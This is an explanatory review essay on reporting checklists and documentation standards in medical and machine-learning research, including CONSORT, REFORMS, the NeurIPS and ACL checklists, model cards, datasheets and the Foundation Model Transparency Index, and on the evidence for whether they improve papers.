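If about one in five claims on a completed checklist is wrong, the checklist is still a useful index to the article but poor evidence that the article is complete. Blanco and colleagues think some authors misunderstand the items. For example, one article stated that a nurse "randomly opened" an envelope, which is not how a random sequence is generated. They also suspect that editors who see a completed checklist assume someone has already dealt with the reporting.

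A mismatch between the checklist and the article is the easiest problem in this section to fix, because anyone can compare the two. Blanco and colleagues suggest that authors cite the section and paragraph for each item, since page numbers change in typesetting. But the comparison only shows whether two documents by the same authors agree. PREDIMED's checklist could have had the randomisation item ticked, with a reference to a matching sentence that was wrong.

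### Adding up the items

Reviewers sometimes use a reporting checklist to score the quality of studies. *Uses and misuses of the STROBE statement* (Da Costa, Cevallos and colleagues, 2011) found that 10 of 19 systematic reviews had misused STROBE in this way.

Some reviews still use reporting checklists to judge the quality of studies. *Impact of Pathway Shape and Length on the Validity of the 6-Minute Walking Test* (2024) rates an article "excellent quality" if it covers at least 80% of the applicable STROBE items and "moderate" if it covers between 50% and 70%. *Systematic Review of Exposure to Polycyclic Aromatic Hydrocarbons and Obstructive Lung Disease* (2021) used STROBE to assess risk of bias and included only articles that scored at least 22 points. It also gives 22 as the lowest possible score. If so, the threshold excluded nothing.

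Two invented trials of a painkiller show how judging a trial by its reporting can mislead. In one, the investigators pin the random allocation list to the clinic wall, so recruiters can see which group the next patient will join. The staff who record the patients' pain know who received the drug. Thirty per cent of the drug group drop out, and the investigators leave them out of the analysis. They report all this and cover all 30 CONSORT items. In the other trial, a central telephone service assigns patients to groups, neither patients nor staff know who received the drug, and 2% drop out. But the published article is short, covers only 15 items and describes the method only as "randomised, double blind". On the scale from the walking-test review, the biased trial is "excellent" and the sound one "moderate".

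The score is misleading because authors earn a point for describing a method, even if the method is poor. A total also gives every item the same weight, so a clear title can offset a failure to report allocation concealment. Puljak (2019), in *Reporting checklists are used as measurement tools for assessing quality*, concedes this about her own earlier work and adds that nobody has validated the checklists as measuring instruments. Even as a measure of reporting alone, a total depends on arbitrary choices. Logullo, MacCarthy and colleagues (2020), in *Reporting guideline checklists are not quality evaluation forms*, point out that the same article can count as well reported in a study with a threshold of 70% of items and badly reported in one with a threshold of 80%. They know of one exception, TRIPOD, a guideline for prediction models whose developers also published a proper scoring form.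 That form also measures only reporting.

Defenders of checklists can rightly reply that readers recognise the first painkiller trial as biased only because its authors reported it fully. A reviewer with a risk-of-bias tool would rate that trial as high risk and give it little weight. The same reviewer would have to rate the second trial as unclear, and might discard a sound result. This is a good argument for complete reporting, but it doesn't justify the score, because the reviewer has to read what the authors wrote under each item, and the total omits that.

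Studies that are reported more completely may still tend to be better studies. In *Artificial intelligence for MRI stroke detection* (2024), studies at low risk of bias reported 84% of the items on a checklist for clinical AI, compared with 63% for the others. Some of that gap may arise because reviewers judge the risk of bias largely from the same articles. A correlation of this size would be little help in judging any particular study.

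### Records outside the article

If investigators register every clinical trial before enrolling anyone, a registry can serve as both the prior public record and the list of all studies run. Readers can then look for switched outcomes and missing trials. But a registry can't show whether the investigators did what they wrote. To check that, somebody has to interview the investigators about their methods, as Wu and colleagues did, or obtain individual patients' data, as researchers did for the gabapentin trials.

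It is less clear who should do the checking. Journals have the most leverage over authors, but an editor who publishes a letter about a switched outcome is also publishing criticism of the journal. Goldacre and colleagues suggested that journals post online every critical letter that meets a basic standard, and state which parts of CONSORT they enforce and which documents they check. They also considered an independent appeals body, which they thought would probably be valuable but could be slow or open to abuse by special interests. They knew of no evidence on whether one would work.

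## What do checklists for machine-learning research ask, and have they changed papers?

Machine-learning experiments consist largely of data and code, so when authors publish both, outsiders can sometimes rerun the experiment and check whether the researchers did what they reported. The field's checklists therefore ask authors to share them as well as describe their methods. Authors at the main conferences share code more often than they used to, but nobody has shown how much of the increase is due to the checklists.

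### REFORMS

*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) is a checklist of 32 items in eight modules for research that uses a machine-learning model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim. It covers, for example, a sociologist's study that trains a model on survey data to find out how predictable children's lives are. It doesn't cover research on better ways to train models, or a social media company's predictions of which advertisements people will click on. The company has less need of a checklist because it soon finds out whether its predictions were right.

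The 19 people who wrote the list came from computer science, mathematics, the social sciences and health research. They started from the steps of a typical project, borrowed from three earlier checklists and revised the draft over several rounds. They agreed on the list among themselves, in a much smaller exercise than the survey behind CONSORT 2025. According to Princeton University's *REFORMS* website, most of them had organised or spoken at a workshop on the reproducibility crisis in this kind of research, so they may not be typical of the researchers who would have to fill in the list.

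| Module | Items | Error it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Study goals | 3 | Stretching a claim to people or situations the study was never about |
| Computational reproducibility | 5 | Mistakes that outsiders cannot find because they cannot rerun the analysis |
| Data quality | 7 | Relying on data that are incomplete, unrepresentative or measure the wrong thing |
| Data preprocessing | 3 | Changing the result by excluding or altering awkward cases |
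| Modelling | 6 | Reporting the luckiest of many models, or comparing a new model with a weak rival |
| Data leakage | 3 | Testing a model with information it would not have in real use |
| Metrics and uncertainty | 3 | Choosing a misleading measure, or mistaking chance for an improvement |
| Generalisability and limitations | 2 | Applying a result where it no longer holds |

The modelling module deals with a problem much like selective reporting in trials. Researchers often train many models and report the best one. If 20 models are each right 70% of the time and make unrelated mistakes, the best of them will score about 76% on average on a test set of 200 cases, just by luck. Readers can allow for this only if the authors explain which models they tried and how they chose among them. Authors must also justify their baselines, the comparison scores against which readers judge a result, because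 almost any new model looks good beside an old one that nobody tuned.

The choice of measure can mislead just as badly. If 95 of every 100 patients don't have a disease, a model that labels everyone healthy is 95% accurate but finds none of the patients who have it. Results can also depend on which data are excluded. Kapoor and colleagues cite research on predicting how widely social media posts spread, in which the apparent predictability depended heavily on the popularity threshold for including a post in the dataset.

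The module on computational reproducibility takes the most work. Authors are supposed to provide the data, the exact version of the code, a description of the computers and software, instructions, and a script that regenerates every result. Promises to share these things later are unreliable. Kapoor and colleagues cite a study of 1,792 papers whose authors had said they would provide data on request, and 93% of those authors did not. Results can be hard to reproduce even when authors are willing to help. The editors of a special journal issue on predicting children's lives spent 13 months trying to rerun the analyses in its 12 papers, and succeeded with seven.

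### Data leakage

Data leakage occurs when a model is trained on information that would not be available in real use, which inflates its measured performance. It happens easily, as an invented example shows. A hospital has five scans from each of 200 patients, half of whom have a certain disease. Researchers train a model on 800 of the 1,000 scans, chosen at random, and test it on the other 200. On average, fewer than one of the test scans comes from a patient with no scans in the training set.

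The model can now get answers right by recognising the patient instead of the disease. Suppose it is correct for 70% of new patients, but recognises the patient in half of the test scans and gets all of those right. The researchers would report a test score of 85% (half of 100% plus half of 70%), but a hospital that used the model on new patients would get 70%.

Researchers can avoid this by keeping all of a patient's scans in the same set, training the model on 160 patients and testing it on the other 40. Under REFORMS, authors explain how they dealt with such overlaps. Without that explanation, a sentence like "we randomly divided the scans into training and test sets" can seem to describe a sound method, as PREDIMED's sentence about its random numbers did.

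Leakage can also come from the choice of inputs. The American company Epic supplied hospitals with a model for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. One of its inputs was whether the patient had been prescribed antibiotics. Doctors usually prescribe these after diagnosing sepsis, so the model was partly predicting a diagnosis that had already been made.

In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) collected reports of leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 fields. Princeton University's running version of their list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields by its May 2024 update. In the AI Snake Oil blog post *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, they suggest that the total is a vast underestimate, which is likely, since nobody has checked most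 papers.

The list is less useful for estimating how common leakage is. Twenty of its 41 sources give the number of papers they examined, and together those twenty found errors in 560 of 1,014 papers, or 55%. But researchers probably look for leakage where they already suspect it, and one review of legal research accounts for 156 of the 560.

Correcting leakage can overturn a paper's conclusion. Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined studies that predicted civil wars and found leakage in four papers comparing complex machine-learning models with logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. After they corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform substantially better than logistic regression in any of the four. They add that nobody could have found these errors by reading the papers. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* mentions a 2020 cancer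 paper in *Nature* that researchers had cited more than 600 times before anyone noticed the leakage.

Kapoor and Narayanan propose that researchers complete a "model info sheet", in which they argue that their study has no leakage. They think these sheets would have exposed the leakage in all four civil war papers. That is plausible, but they already knew what the errors were when they made this judgment. They acknowledge that readers can verify a sheet only if they can rerun the analysis.

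There appears to be no published test of whether authors who use REFORMS write more complete papers or make fewer mistakes. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) also objects that someone who had invented their results could easily fill in the checklist. The same is true of CONSORT, but REFORMS is meant to catch honest mistakes, and the leakage survey suggests there are many of them.

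### What NeurIPS requires

REFORMS is voluntary unless a journal adopts it. Most compulsory checklists in machine learning come from conferences, which are the field's main publication venues and review full papers much as journals do. NeurIPS (Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), one of the most prominent, began requiring a reproducibility checklist in 2019.

Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, describe this checklist, which they based partly on *Nature*'s list for the life sciences. Authors answered "yes", "no" or "not applicable" to questions about their methods, data, code and results. In 87% of submissions, authors said they had clearly defined their measures or statistics, but in 36% they answered that error bars, which show the uncertainty in a result, did not apply. Only 9% of submissions were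 mainly theoretical, so many of the authors who gave that answer must have run experiments.

NeurIPS (2021) introduced a broader paper checklist that also drew on model cards and datasheets, standard descriptions of models and datasets. By 2024 it had 15 questions. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) lists them in full. The first eight concern the science: whether the claims match the results, what the limitations are, whether proofs are complete, whether readers have what they need to reproduce the experiments, whether data and code are open, how the models were trained and tested, how uncertain the results are, and what computing resources were used. The other seven cover ethics, effects on society, safeguards for releasing risky models or data, licences, documentation and the treatment of human participants.

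The official instructions for the NeurIPS checklist appear in the appendix of *From Training to Deployment* (2026), an unrelated paper. Organisers reject any paper submitted without the checklist. Reviewers take the answers into account, and NeurIPS publishes the final version with the paper. But authors don't have to do what the questions describe. NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers in its current handbook that answering "no" is typically not a reason to reject a paper, and it encourages but does not require authors to submit code. As with *Nature*'s checklist, authors can comply by admitting that they did not take a precaution.

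That is a reasonable policy, since punishing honest answers would encourage dishonest ones. Oddly, "N/A" on the NeurIPS form can mean either that a question is not applicable or that the information is not available. A reader who sees it beside the question on computing resources can't tell from the answer alone whether the paper had no experiments or the authors didn't know what resources their experiments had used. Authors must also add a sentence or two of justification, which may clear this up.

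### What the ACL conferences require

Language-technology conferences run by the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) introduced their own reproducibility checklist in 2020. The current version, the Responsible NLP Research checklist, also covers ethics and social impact. ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions, asks authors who answer "yes" to name the section containing the information, and authors who answer "no" to explain why or supply what is missing. A justified "no" is acceptable, but submissions are rejected without review if their authors systematically fail to follow these instructions.

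A checklist answer is much easier to check when it names the relevant section of the paper. Since 2025 the public can also check the answers, which now appear as an appendix to each accepted paper. ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) announced the change and warned that misleading answers can lead to rejection.

Practice at other conferences varies. According to *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025), AAAI, a general AI conference, has required a checklist since 2021, and IJCAI has its reviewers score reproducibility. COLT, a theory conference, has no checklist but expects complete proofs.

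### Code sharing before and after the checklist

Fewer than half of the papers accepted at NeurIPS in 2018 had code by the time authors submitted the final version. In 2019, the first year of the compulsory checklist, 74.4% did, according to Pineau and colleagues. Kapoor and colleagues link this rise to the checklist, but NeurIPS also adopted a policy that year of expecting, though not requiring, authors to submit code with accepted papers. Either the checklist or the policy could have produced the increase.

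In 2019 the organisers of ICML, another large conference, encouraged authors to submit code and told them that reviewers would consider it. They did not adapt the NeurIPS checklist until the following year, yet 67% of the papers accepted in 2019 had code, which suggests that the request mattered more than the checklist. Pineau and colleagues themselves write that they have no conclusive evidence that any part of the NeurIPS programme improved the papers.

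*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) compares yearly trends at five conferences before and after each introduced a checklist or similar guidance. The table shows the average yearly change in the share of papers with open code at four of these conferences.

| Conference | Before (points per year) | After (points per year) |
|---|---|---|
| AAAI | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| ICML | 5.7 | 1.4 |
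| IJCAI | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| NeurIPS | 5.0 | 4.9 |

Code sharing was already becoming more common before the checklists arrived, and its growth did not speed up noticeably afterward. At ICML growth slowed, perhaps because most authors willing to share were already doing so. Comparing growth rates before and after gives better evidence than comparing two years, but it cannot detect a sudden jump. If a checklist raised sharing by 15 points in its first year and the old trend then resumed from the higher level, the slopes before and after would be the same. A full interrupted time series would test for both a jump and a change in slope.

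These figures also depend on what counts as sharing. At NeurIPS in 2019, authors said they had provided code at the outset for about 40% of submissions, but reviewers confirmed this for only 71.5% of those. Links can also be empty. *Position* (2026), which covers leading conferences from 2021 to 2025, reports one count in which a language model found links to code in 1,851 papers from 2025, but training or test code was available for 1,108.

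Available code is useful only if somebody looks at it. In 2019, NeurIPS reviewers reported in 5,298 responses that code was available. They said they had looked at it in 2,255 of these and that it had helped in 1,315. Volunteers in the conference's reproducibility challenge, many of them students doing a course project, checked more thoroughly. They chose 173 papers, about an eighth of those accepted, and tried to reproduce the findings. According to *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (2026), the challenge became an official part of NeurIPS in 2026, with its reports presented alongside other papers.

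### How authors answer the questions

*Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) analysed the checklists of 10,405 papers submitted to four language-technology conferences in 2020 and 2021. Authors answered "yes" to 63% of the questions, but only 46% reported a link to their code. Magnusson and colleagues estimate that the true figure could be about 33%, because NeurIPS reviewers had been unable to confirm many such claims.

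To see whether reporting had improved, they compared the answers with 50 papers from 2018 that other researchers had checked by hand. Eight of ten items had become more common. This comparison probably exaggerates the improvement, because authors judged their own papers in the later period, while independent readers judged the 2018 papers. The answers hardly changed across the four conferences, which took place within about a year, so any initial improvement seems to have levelled off.

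Papers with more "yes" answers were more likely to be accepted, but those with "yes" to everything were accepted less often than this trend predicted. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some researchers ticked every box without reading the questions. If so, it is encouraging that reviewers were not fooled. The overall association doesn't show that completing more items gets a paper accepted, because careful researchers may both report more and do better work.

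*Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (2026) examines the first large set of public answers, from 3,124 papers at the EMNLP conference in 2025. It finds that authors did better on reproducibility than on ethics and social impact, and that most dismissed the possible risks of their work. An example of such an answer appears in the *Responsible NLP Checklist* that Garg, Prasad and colleagues (2025) published for their paper on the evaluation of peer reviews written by AI. They marked the question about potential risks as not applicable and left the space for an explanation blank.

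### A language model that checks the answers

At NeurIPS 2024, Goldberg and colleagues offered authors a tool that did part of what David Blanco had done by hand at *BMJ Open*. Authors could upload a paper and its completed checklist before the submission deadline. For each of the 15 questions, GPT-4 checked the author's answer and justification against the paper for discrepancies and suggested improvements. The tool showed the results to authors but not to reviewers.

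Authors made 234 submissions to the tool. Of the 78 people who answered a survey afterwards, more than 70% found it useful and a similar share intended to change their paper or checklist. Of the 52 who described problems, 20 said the tool was inaccurate and 14 said it was too strict. It typically made four to six points per question, or roughly 60 to 90 per paper, and some authors may have struggled to pick out the important ones.

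In 40 cases, authors submitted a paper to the tool a second time, usually with much longer justifications in the checklist. They may have added missing details to the paper, or only learned how to get better assessments from the tool. Goldberg and colleagues showed that authors could do the latter without changing the paper. When they used AI to rewrite justifications, inventing support where necessary, the tool's assessments became significantly more lenient. A newer model than GPT-4 would probably make fewer mistakes, but no model can determine from a paper and its checklist alone whether the authors ran the experiments as they described.

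Goldberg and colleagues do not claim that the tool caused any improvement. The users had volunteered in response to a blog post and may have been unusually conscientious, and the study had no comparison group of similar authors without the tool. To measure its effect, the organisers could have given a random half of the volunteers access and asked assessors to compare all the final papers without knowing who had used it. None of the NeurIPS or ACL evidence comes from such an experiment, although one would be practical. NeurIPS receives thousands of papers a year and already runs randomised experiments on its reviewing process.

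Conferences introduced checklists in different years, so if randomisation proved impossible, researchers could compare the change in papers at a conference that had just adopted one with the change at others that had not yet done so. This would separate the effect of a checklist from trends affecting the whole field, as long as the adopting conference did not change its code policy at the same time.

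### Medical checklists for AI

Medical researchers have extended their own guidelines to cover AI. CONSORT-AI, published in 2020, is for trials that test an AI tool on patients. Authors report which version of the tool they used, because a later one might behave differently. They also report how they selected the tool's inputs and what they did with unusable ones. Finally, they describe how people worked with the tool, what expertise those users needed, and how the tool's output influenced decisions.

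The item on inputs can make a large difference to the reported result. For example, nurses might take 1,000 photographs for a tool that diagnoses skin conditions, then discard 200 because they are blurred. If the tool is right about 720 of the remaining 800, its accuracy is 90% for usable photographs, but a clinic relying on it would get a correct diagnosis from only 72% of the photographs it took.

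TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, updates the TRIPOD guideline for prediction models to cover machine learning. The *Protocol for development of a reporting guideline (TRIPOD-AI)* describes how its developers first reviewed published studies to find out what authors were leaving out. TRIPOD-LLM followed in 2025 for studies of language models, whose answers depend on the model version and the wording of the prompt. Such details also matter in research on reporting, where Tsybulnik and colleagues got very different scores from three models.

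There is little evidence on whether these guidelines improve papers. *Using machine learning methods to predict all-cause somatic hospitalizations in adults*, a systematic review, found that studies following the original TRIPOD scored better than those that did not, but researchers who choose to follow a guideline may well be more careful in other ways. *Consolidated Reporting Guidelines for Prognostic and Diagnostic Machine Learning Models (CREMLS)* combines earlier checklists into one that all journals from the publisher JMIR now use.

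### Applying these checklists to private models

The REFORMS and conference checklists are designed mainly for authors who can share their data and code. A company reporting on a private model often can't or won't share them. It could still answer 27 of the 32 REFORMS items, since only five concern the materials for rerunning the study, but readers would have to take most of its answers on trust. For instance, a high test score might reflect memory instead of ability if the test questions were also in the model's training data. Authors following REFORMS would address this under data leakage, but only the developer of a private model can search its training data for the questions.

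Researchers who test someone else's private model face the same difficulty. ACL Rolling Review asks for the number of parameters (the learned numbers in a model) even for well-known models, and outsiders cannot supply it if the developer keeps it secret. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that proprietary models can change without adequate notice, and they leave authors and referees to decide whether REFORMS is useful in such cases. For confidential data, they suggest releasing a synthetic imitation so that others can test the code. An imitation of a private model would not help in the same way, because readers want to verify the behaviour of the model itself.

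Commercial secrecy does not always prevent code release or replication. When NeurIPS introduced its code policy, some industry researchers objected that their software was proprietary, but most industry papers had code by the final deadline. Pineau and colleagues also note that other teams reproduced two very expensive systems, the Go-playing program AlphaGo and the language model BERT, within months of their release. However, those teams had published descriptions to work from.

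The ACL data suggest that authors who don't share their materials often describe them less fully too. Among papers without code, 30% gave all the requested details about computing resources, running time and model size, and 21% gave none. Authors who collected new data but did not share it were 14 percentage points less likely than those who shared it to describe how they had collected it. Some may have been unable to share their materials or describe them, but the pattern gives little reason to expect authors to make up for withheld materials with fuller descriptions.

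REFORMS also works best when a study measures how well a model predicts something that researchers can look up, such as whether a patient had sepsis. Some safety results are similar. For example, a developer's claim that a filter blocks 99% of harmful requests would be too high if the filter had been trained on the test requests. But in a test of dangerous capabilities, a *low* score is reassuring, so the most important errors are those that make a model look weaker than it is. A developer might give the model a poor prompt, too few attempts or no access to the tools that a determined criminal would use.

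Such choices are part of elicitation, which means the prompts, tools, extra training and number of attempts used to draw out what a model can do. REFORMS asks authors to describe and justify their modelling decisions, which covers some of this, but no item asks them to show they tried hard enough to get a high score. The NeurIPS checklist asks about safeguards for risky models, but authors can answer by describing the safeguards without reporting whether they work. A 2026 proposal would add specific NeurIPS rules for safety claims.

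## What do model cards and datasheets disclose, and how fully are they completed?

Before AI developers published long model reports, researchers proposed two shorter documents: model cards, which describe trained models, and datasheets, which describe datasets. Both help people decide whether to use a model or dataset, but they offer little help in judging a particular test result. Developers also often leave out the parts that a cautious user would most want to see.

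### Model cards

Model cards were a response to failures discovered only after companies had released their software. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face recognition systems did not detect her face. She and Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote both the model card and datasheet proposals, then tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender. The programs were nearly perfect for lighter-skinned men but wrong for up to 33% of darker-skinned women, and the documentation for such software gave buyers little warning.

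Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed that every released model come with one or two pages on what it is for and how well it performs, with results broken down by group. Their example is a card for a program that detects smiles in photographs. It has nine sections:

| Section | Entry for the smile detector |
|---|---|
| Model details | Version 1, a neural network built in 2018 by researchers at Google and the University of Toronto |
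| Intended use | Adding cartoon smiles to photos, finding photos of smiling people, describing pictures to blind people; not for judging emotions |
| Factors | Results by gender and age group; race, skin type, lighting and camera may also matter |
| Metrics | Four error rates, such as the share of real smiles that the model misses |
| Evaluation data | The test portion of CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photos |
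| Training data | The training portion of CelebA |
| Quantitative analyses | The error rates for each group, with 95% confidence intervals |
| Ethical considerations | The photos show public figures, and the model infers nothing new about them |
| Caveats and recommendations | No results by race or skin type, and only two categories for gender |

The breakdown by group matters because an average can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a model is right about 95% of 900 photos but only 60% of another 100, all of older men. Its overall accuracy of 91.5% doesn't reveal that it is wrong about 40% of the photos of older men. Similarly, when the real detector labelled an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than when it gave that label to people in other groups.

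Mitchell and colleagues also wrote a card comparing two versions of a program that rates how toxic an online comment is. Version 1 did badly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", while version 5 treated different groups more equally. A card is therefore reliable only if the developer updates it with each release. The card describes the program's proprietary training data only briefly, which the format allows because Mitchell and colleagues did not want to force companies to reveal trade secrets.

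### Datasheets

Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, borrowed their idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics and test results. Their questions for the creators of a dataset fall into seven groups:

- **Motivation:** who made it, for what purpose and with whose money?
- **Composition:** what does it contain, and what errors or gaps does it have?
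- **Collection:** how did the creators obtain the data, and did the people in it consent?
- **Processing:** what did the creators remove, change or label?
- **Uses:** what is it suitable for, and what should nobody use it for?
- **Distribution:** who can obtain it, and under what licence?
- **Maintenance:** who corrects errors, and will old versions stay available?

Dataset creators are supposed to read the questions before they collect data, while they can still change their plans. Gebru and colleagues oppose automating the process because they want creators to think about the answers. The researchers refined the questions over about a year, partly by watching product teams at two large American technology companies try to answer them. The teams tended to avoid questions on law and ethics when these were in a separate section, so the researchers removed that section and put relevant questions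 in the others.

"Datasheets for Datasets" includes an example datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of news photographs released in 2007 for face recognition research. The collection contains 13,233 images of 5,749 people. (A table in the datasheet gives 5,649 people, but the 1,680 with several photos and the 4,069 with one add up to 5,749.) More than three-quarters of the people are men, about 84% are White, and fewer than 2% are aged 20 or under. The creators did not ask for consent because the photos had already appeared in the news. The answer to the question about ethical review is "Unknown".

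A company developing a face scanner for schools could see from this datasheet that a good score on these photos is poor evidence that the scanner works on children. According to the datasheet, nobody appears in both the training and test photos, which rules out data leakage where a model recognises someone it saw in training.

### Describing a product instead of a study

An article that follows CONSORT describes one study, while a model card describes a product that its developer may have tested in dozens of ways. This difference hardly matters for the smile detector, because the model gives one answer per photo and the photos and correct labels are public. A chatbot's score also depends on elicitation and on the grader (the person, program or model that marks each answer as a success or failure).

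Suppose a chatbot has a 20% chance of answering each of 100 hard questions correctly on any attempt. It will score about 20% with one attempt per question, but about 67% if the developer allows five attempts and counts a question as solved when any of them succeeds. The developer could publish either figure in a model card with all nine sections filled in. The metrics section covers how the developer calculated its results, so a careful author would mention the five attempts, but no section covers prompts, tools or graders.

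Model cards also have no equivalent of trial registration, so readers can't tell whether the developer planned the published tests in advance, or ran others and left them out.

Safety results have the same gap. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, give the example of a developer who reports that a model refuses 94% of harmful prompts. To evaluate this claim, outsiders would need the prompts, the scoring rules, the model version and a description of how raters judged the answers. They write that developers typically withhold the prompts and omit the instructions given to human raters.

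*Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes one remedy, a separate document that describes each benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) and logs every test run, including the prompts, the model's answers and the settings.

### How many cards are complete?

The largest study of model cards, *What's documented in AI?* (Liang et al., 2024), covers Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets. The site had 74,970 models in October 2022, and 32,111 of them (42.8%) had a card. Those models accounted for 90.5% of all downloads. The most popular models also had longer cards.

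Many of the 32,111 cards contained little information. Developers filled in the training section most often, and the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often. Someone choosing a model was therefore more likely to find out how it was trained than how well it worked or when it was likely to fail.

Liang and colleagues also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Adding a card was moderately associated with a rise in weekly downloads. Developers may therefore benefit from writing one, but download counts don't show whether people read the cards or chose more suitable models as a result.

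*Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024), a study of 7,433 dataset cards on the same site, found a similar pattern. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had cards with every recommended section filled in, compared with 7.9% of datasets with no downloads. The section on what to consider before using the data, where creators are supposed to discuss biases and limitations, made up only about 2% of the text.

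*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) gives a more favourable picture of some sections. More than 90% of the 100 Hugging Face model cards it covers included the model's architecture, computing requirements and evaluation metrics. About 60% mentioned unsuitable uses, and only about 20% dealt with interpretability, meaning whether people can understand why the model gives a particular answer. Practice may have improved since 2022, or these 100 cards may be better than most. Naming a metric is also much easier than reporting a proper evaluation.

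### From two pages to 30,000 words

Companies with the most capable models now publish much longer documents. *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) collects 22 model and system cards that total about 476,000 words. The system cards average about 30,700 words, or roughly 60 pages.

Part of the reason is that the models do more. A smile detector has one function, and its developer can describe its uses and errors on a page. A general-purpose model can write software, answer medical questions and help plan laboratory work, and each ability needs its own tests. Many leading companies have also committed to testing their models for dangerous capabilities. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) describes how companies publish the results in their model reports and cite them to support claims about a model's level of risk. Such documents were meant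 to help users choose a model, and developers now also use them to justify releasing it.

The extra length has not made models easy to compare. Campsie and colleagues say that companies often test different things, and that even when two report the same benchmark, they may have used different versions, tools or settings. Some reports contain dozens of quantitative tests and others only a handful. xAI did not publish an extensive card for any Grok model until Grok 4.6 in August 2026. To make comparison easier, Campsie and colleagues reduced the documents to the size of trading cards. Their website, Free Systems' *Model Cards*, now covers 28 models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, whose documentation is about 28,000 words long.

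Cards for single-purpose models still exist and can be very useful. In November 2026 OpenAI released an image classifier that detects child sexual abuse material, with a model card that included details of its evaluation. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) write in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that platforms had previously relied on fewer than a handful of classifiers, whose makers disclosed very little about them. A platform needs to know how often such a classifier is wrong, because a missed image leaves a child exposed and a false alarm could lead to an accusation against an innocent user. Margaret Mitchell, who led the original model card proposal, co-wrote the article.

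### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the broadest measurement of what the large developers disclose. A foundation model is one that people can adapt to many uses. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 concern the resources used to build a model, such as data and computing power; 30 concern the model and its tests; and 36 concern its use after release.

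The researchers invited 23 companies to report on their flagship model as of May 2025, and seven did so. For six others, including Anthropic and xAI, they compiled reports from public documents with the help of an AI agent. Two people scored every indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then dispute the scores or disclose more, which raised the average score by nearly 10 points.

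The final average was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, got no points for basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture. The original model card put details of this kind in its first section, but a developer can now write tens of thousands of words about a model without including them.

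Companies were much more willing to publish test results than the means of checking them:

| Disclosure | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the capability tests | 2 |
| Results of risk tests, published at release | 4 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 1 |
| Names of outside parties hired to test for risks | 5 |
| Results of tests of the model's safeguards | 3 |
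| Code and prompts for repeating the safeguard tests | 0 |
| Overlap between training data and capability tests | 0 |

Wan and colleagues suggest a commercial reason why companies disclose more about their models' capabilities than about the risks. High capability scores help sell a model, whereas a published risk could help someone sue the company.

The last row of the table affects how readers should interpret the first, since a model can score well by remembering test questions from its training data. Readers could allow for this if the developer reported the overlap between the test and the training data and gave a separate score for questions the model had not been trained on. No company, not even IBM, adequately disclosed the overlap.

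The 2025 average is close to the 2023 average of 37 and below the 2024 average of 58. Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency has deteriorated, but the scores are not directly comparable because both the indicators and the sample of companies changed. The researchers kept only nine indicators unchanged, derived 36 from earlier ones and wrote 55 new ones. They also made some criteria stricter. Companies once earned a point for any clear description of several capabilities, and now have to list those they specifically trained the model to have. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, lists four companies scored for the first time, and two of these, xAI and Midjourney, came last.

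Some of the decline is clearly real. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. The number of companies submitting reports also fell from 14 to seven. This probably lowered the scores, because companies had used their 2024 reports to publish much new information. Mistral, which did not submit a report in 2025, lost 37 points, while Amazon, which did, lost only two. Comparing only the nine unchanged indicators would be fairer, but they are too few to show much about transparency in general.

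There appears to be no 2026 edition of the index yet, and the leading companies have since replaced the models that the researchers scored. Like other checklist totals, the index also has the weakness of counting every item equally. A company gets one point for publishing its model team's organisation chart and one for reporting the overlap between training and test data, although the overlap is far more useful to someone reading a test result.

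### Objections and replies

Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that datasheets take time to write and may create legal risks or reveal proprietary information. They expect creators to spend less time answering individual questions about their data, and argue that the benefits significantly outweigh the drawbacks, though they measure neither. The work involved may well explain many of the thin cards on Hugging Face, where anyone can share a model, but it is a less convincing excuse for large companies. One company told Wan and colleagues that its team was too busy to prepare a report. But a developer that publishes 30,000 words about a model could add a line about its size, so secrecy is a likelier reason for leaving it out.

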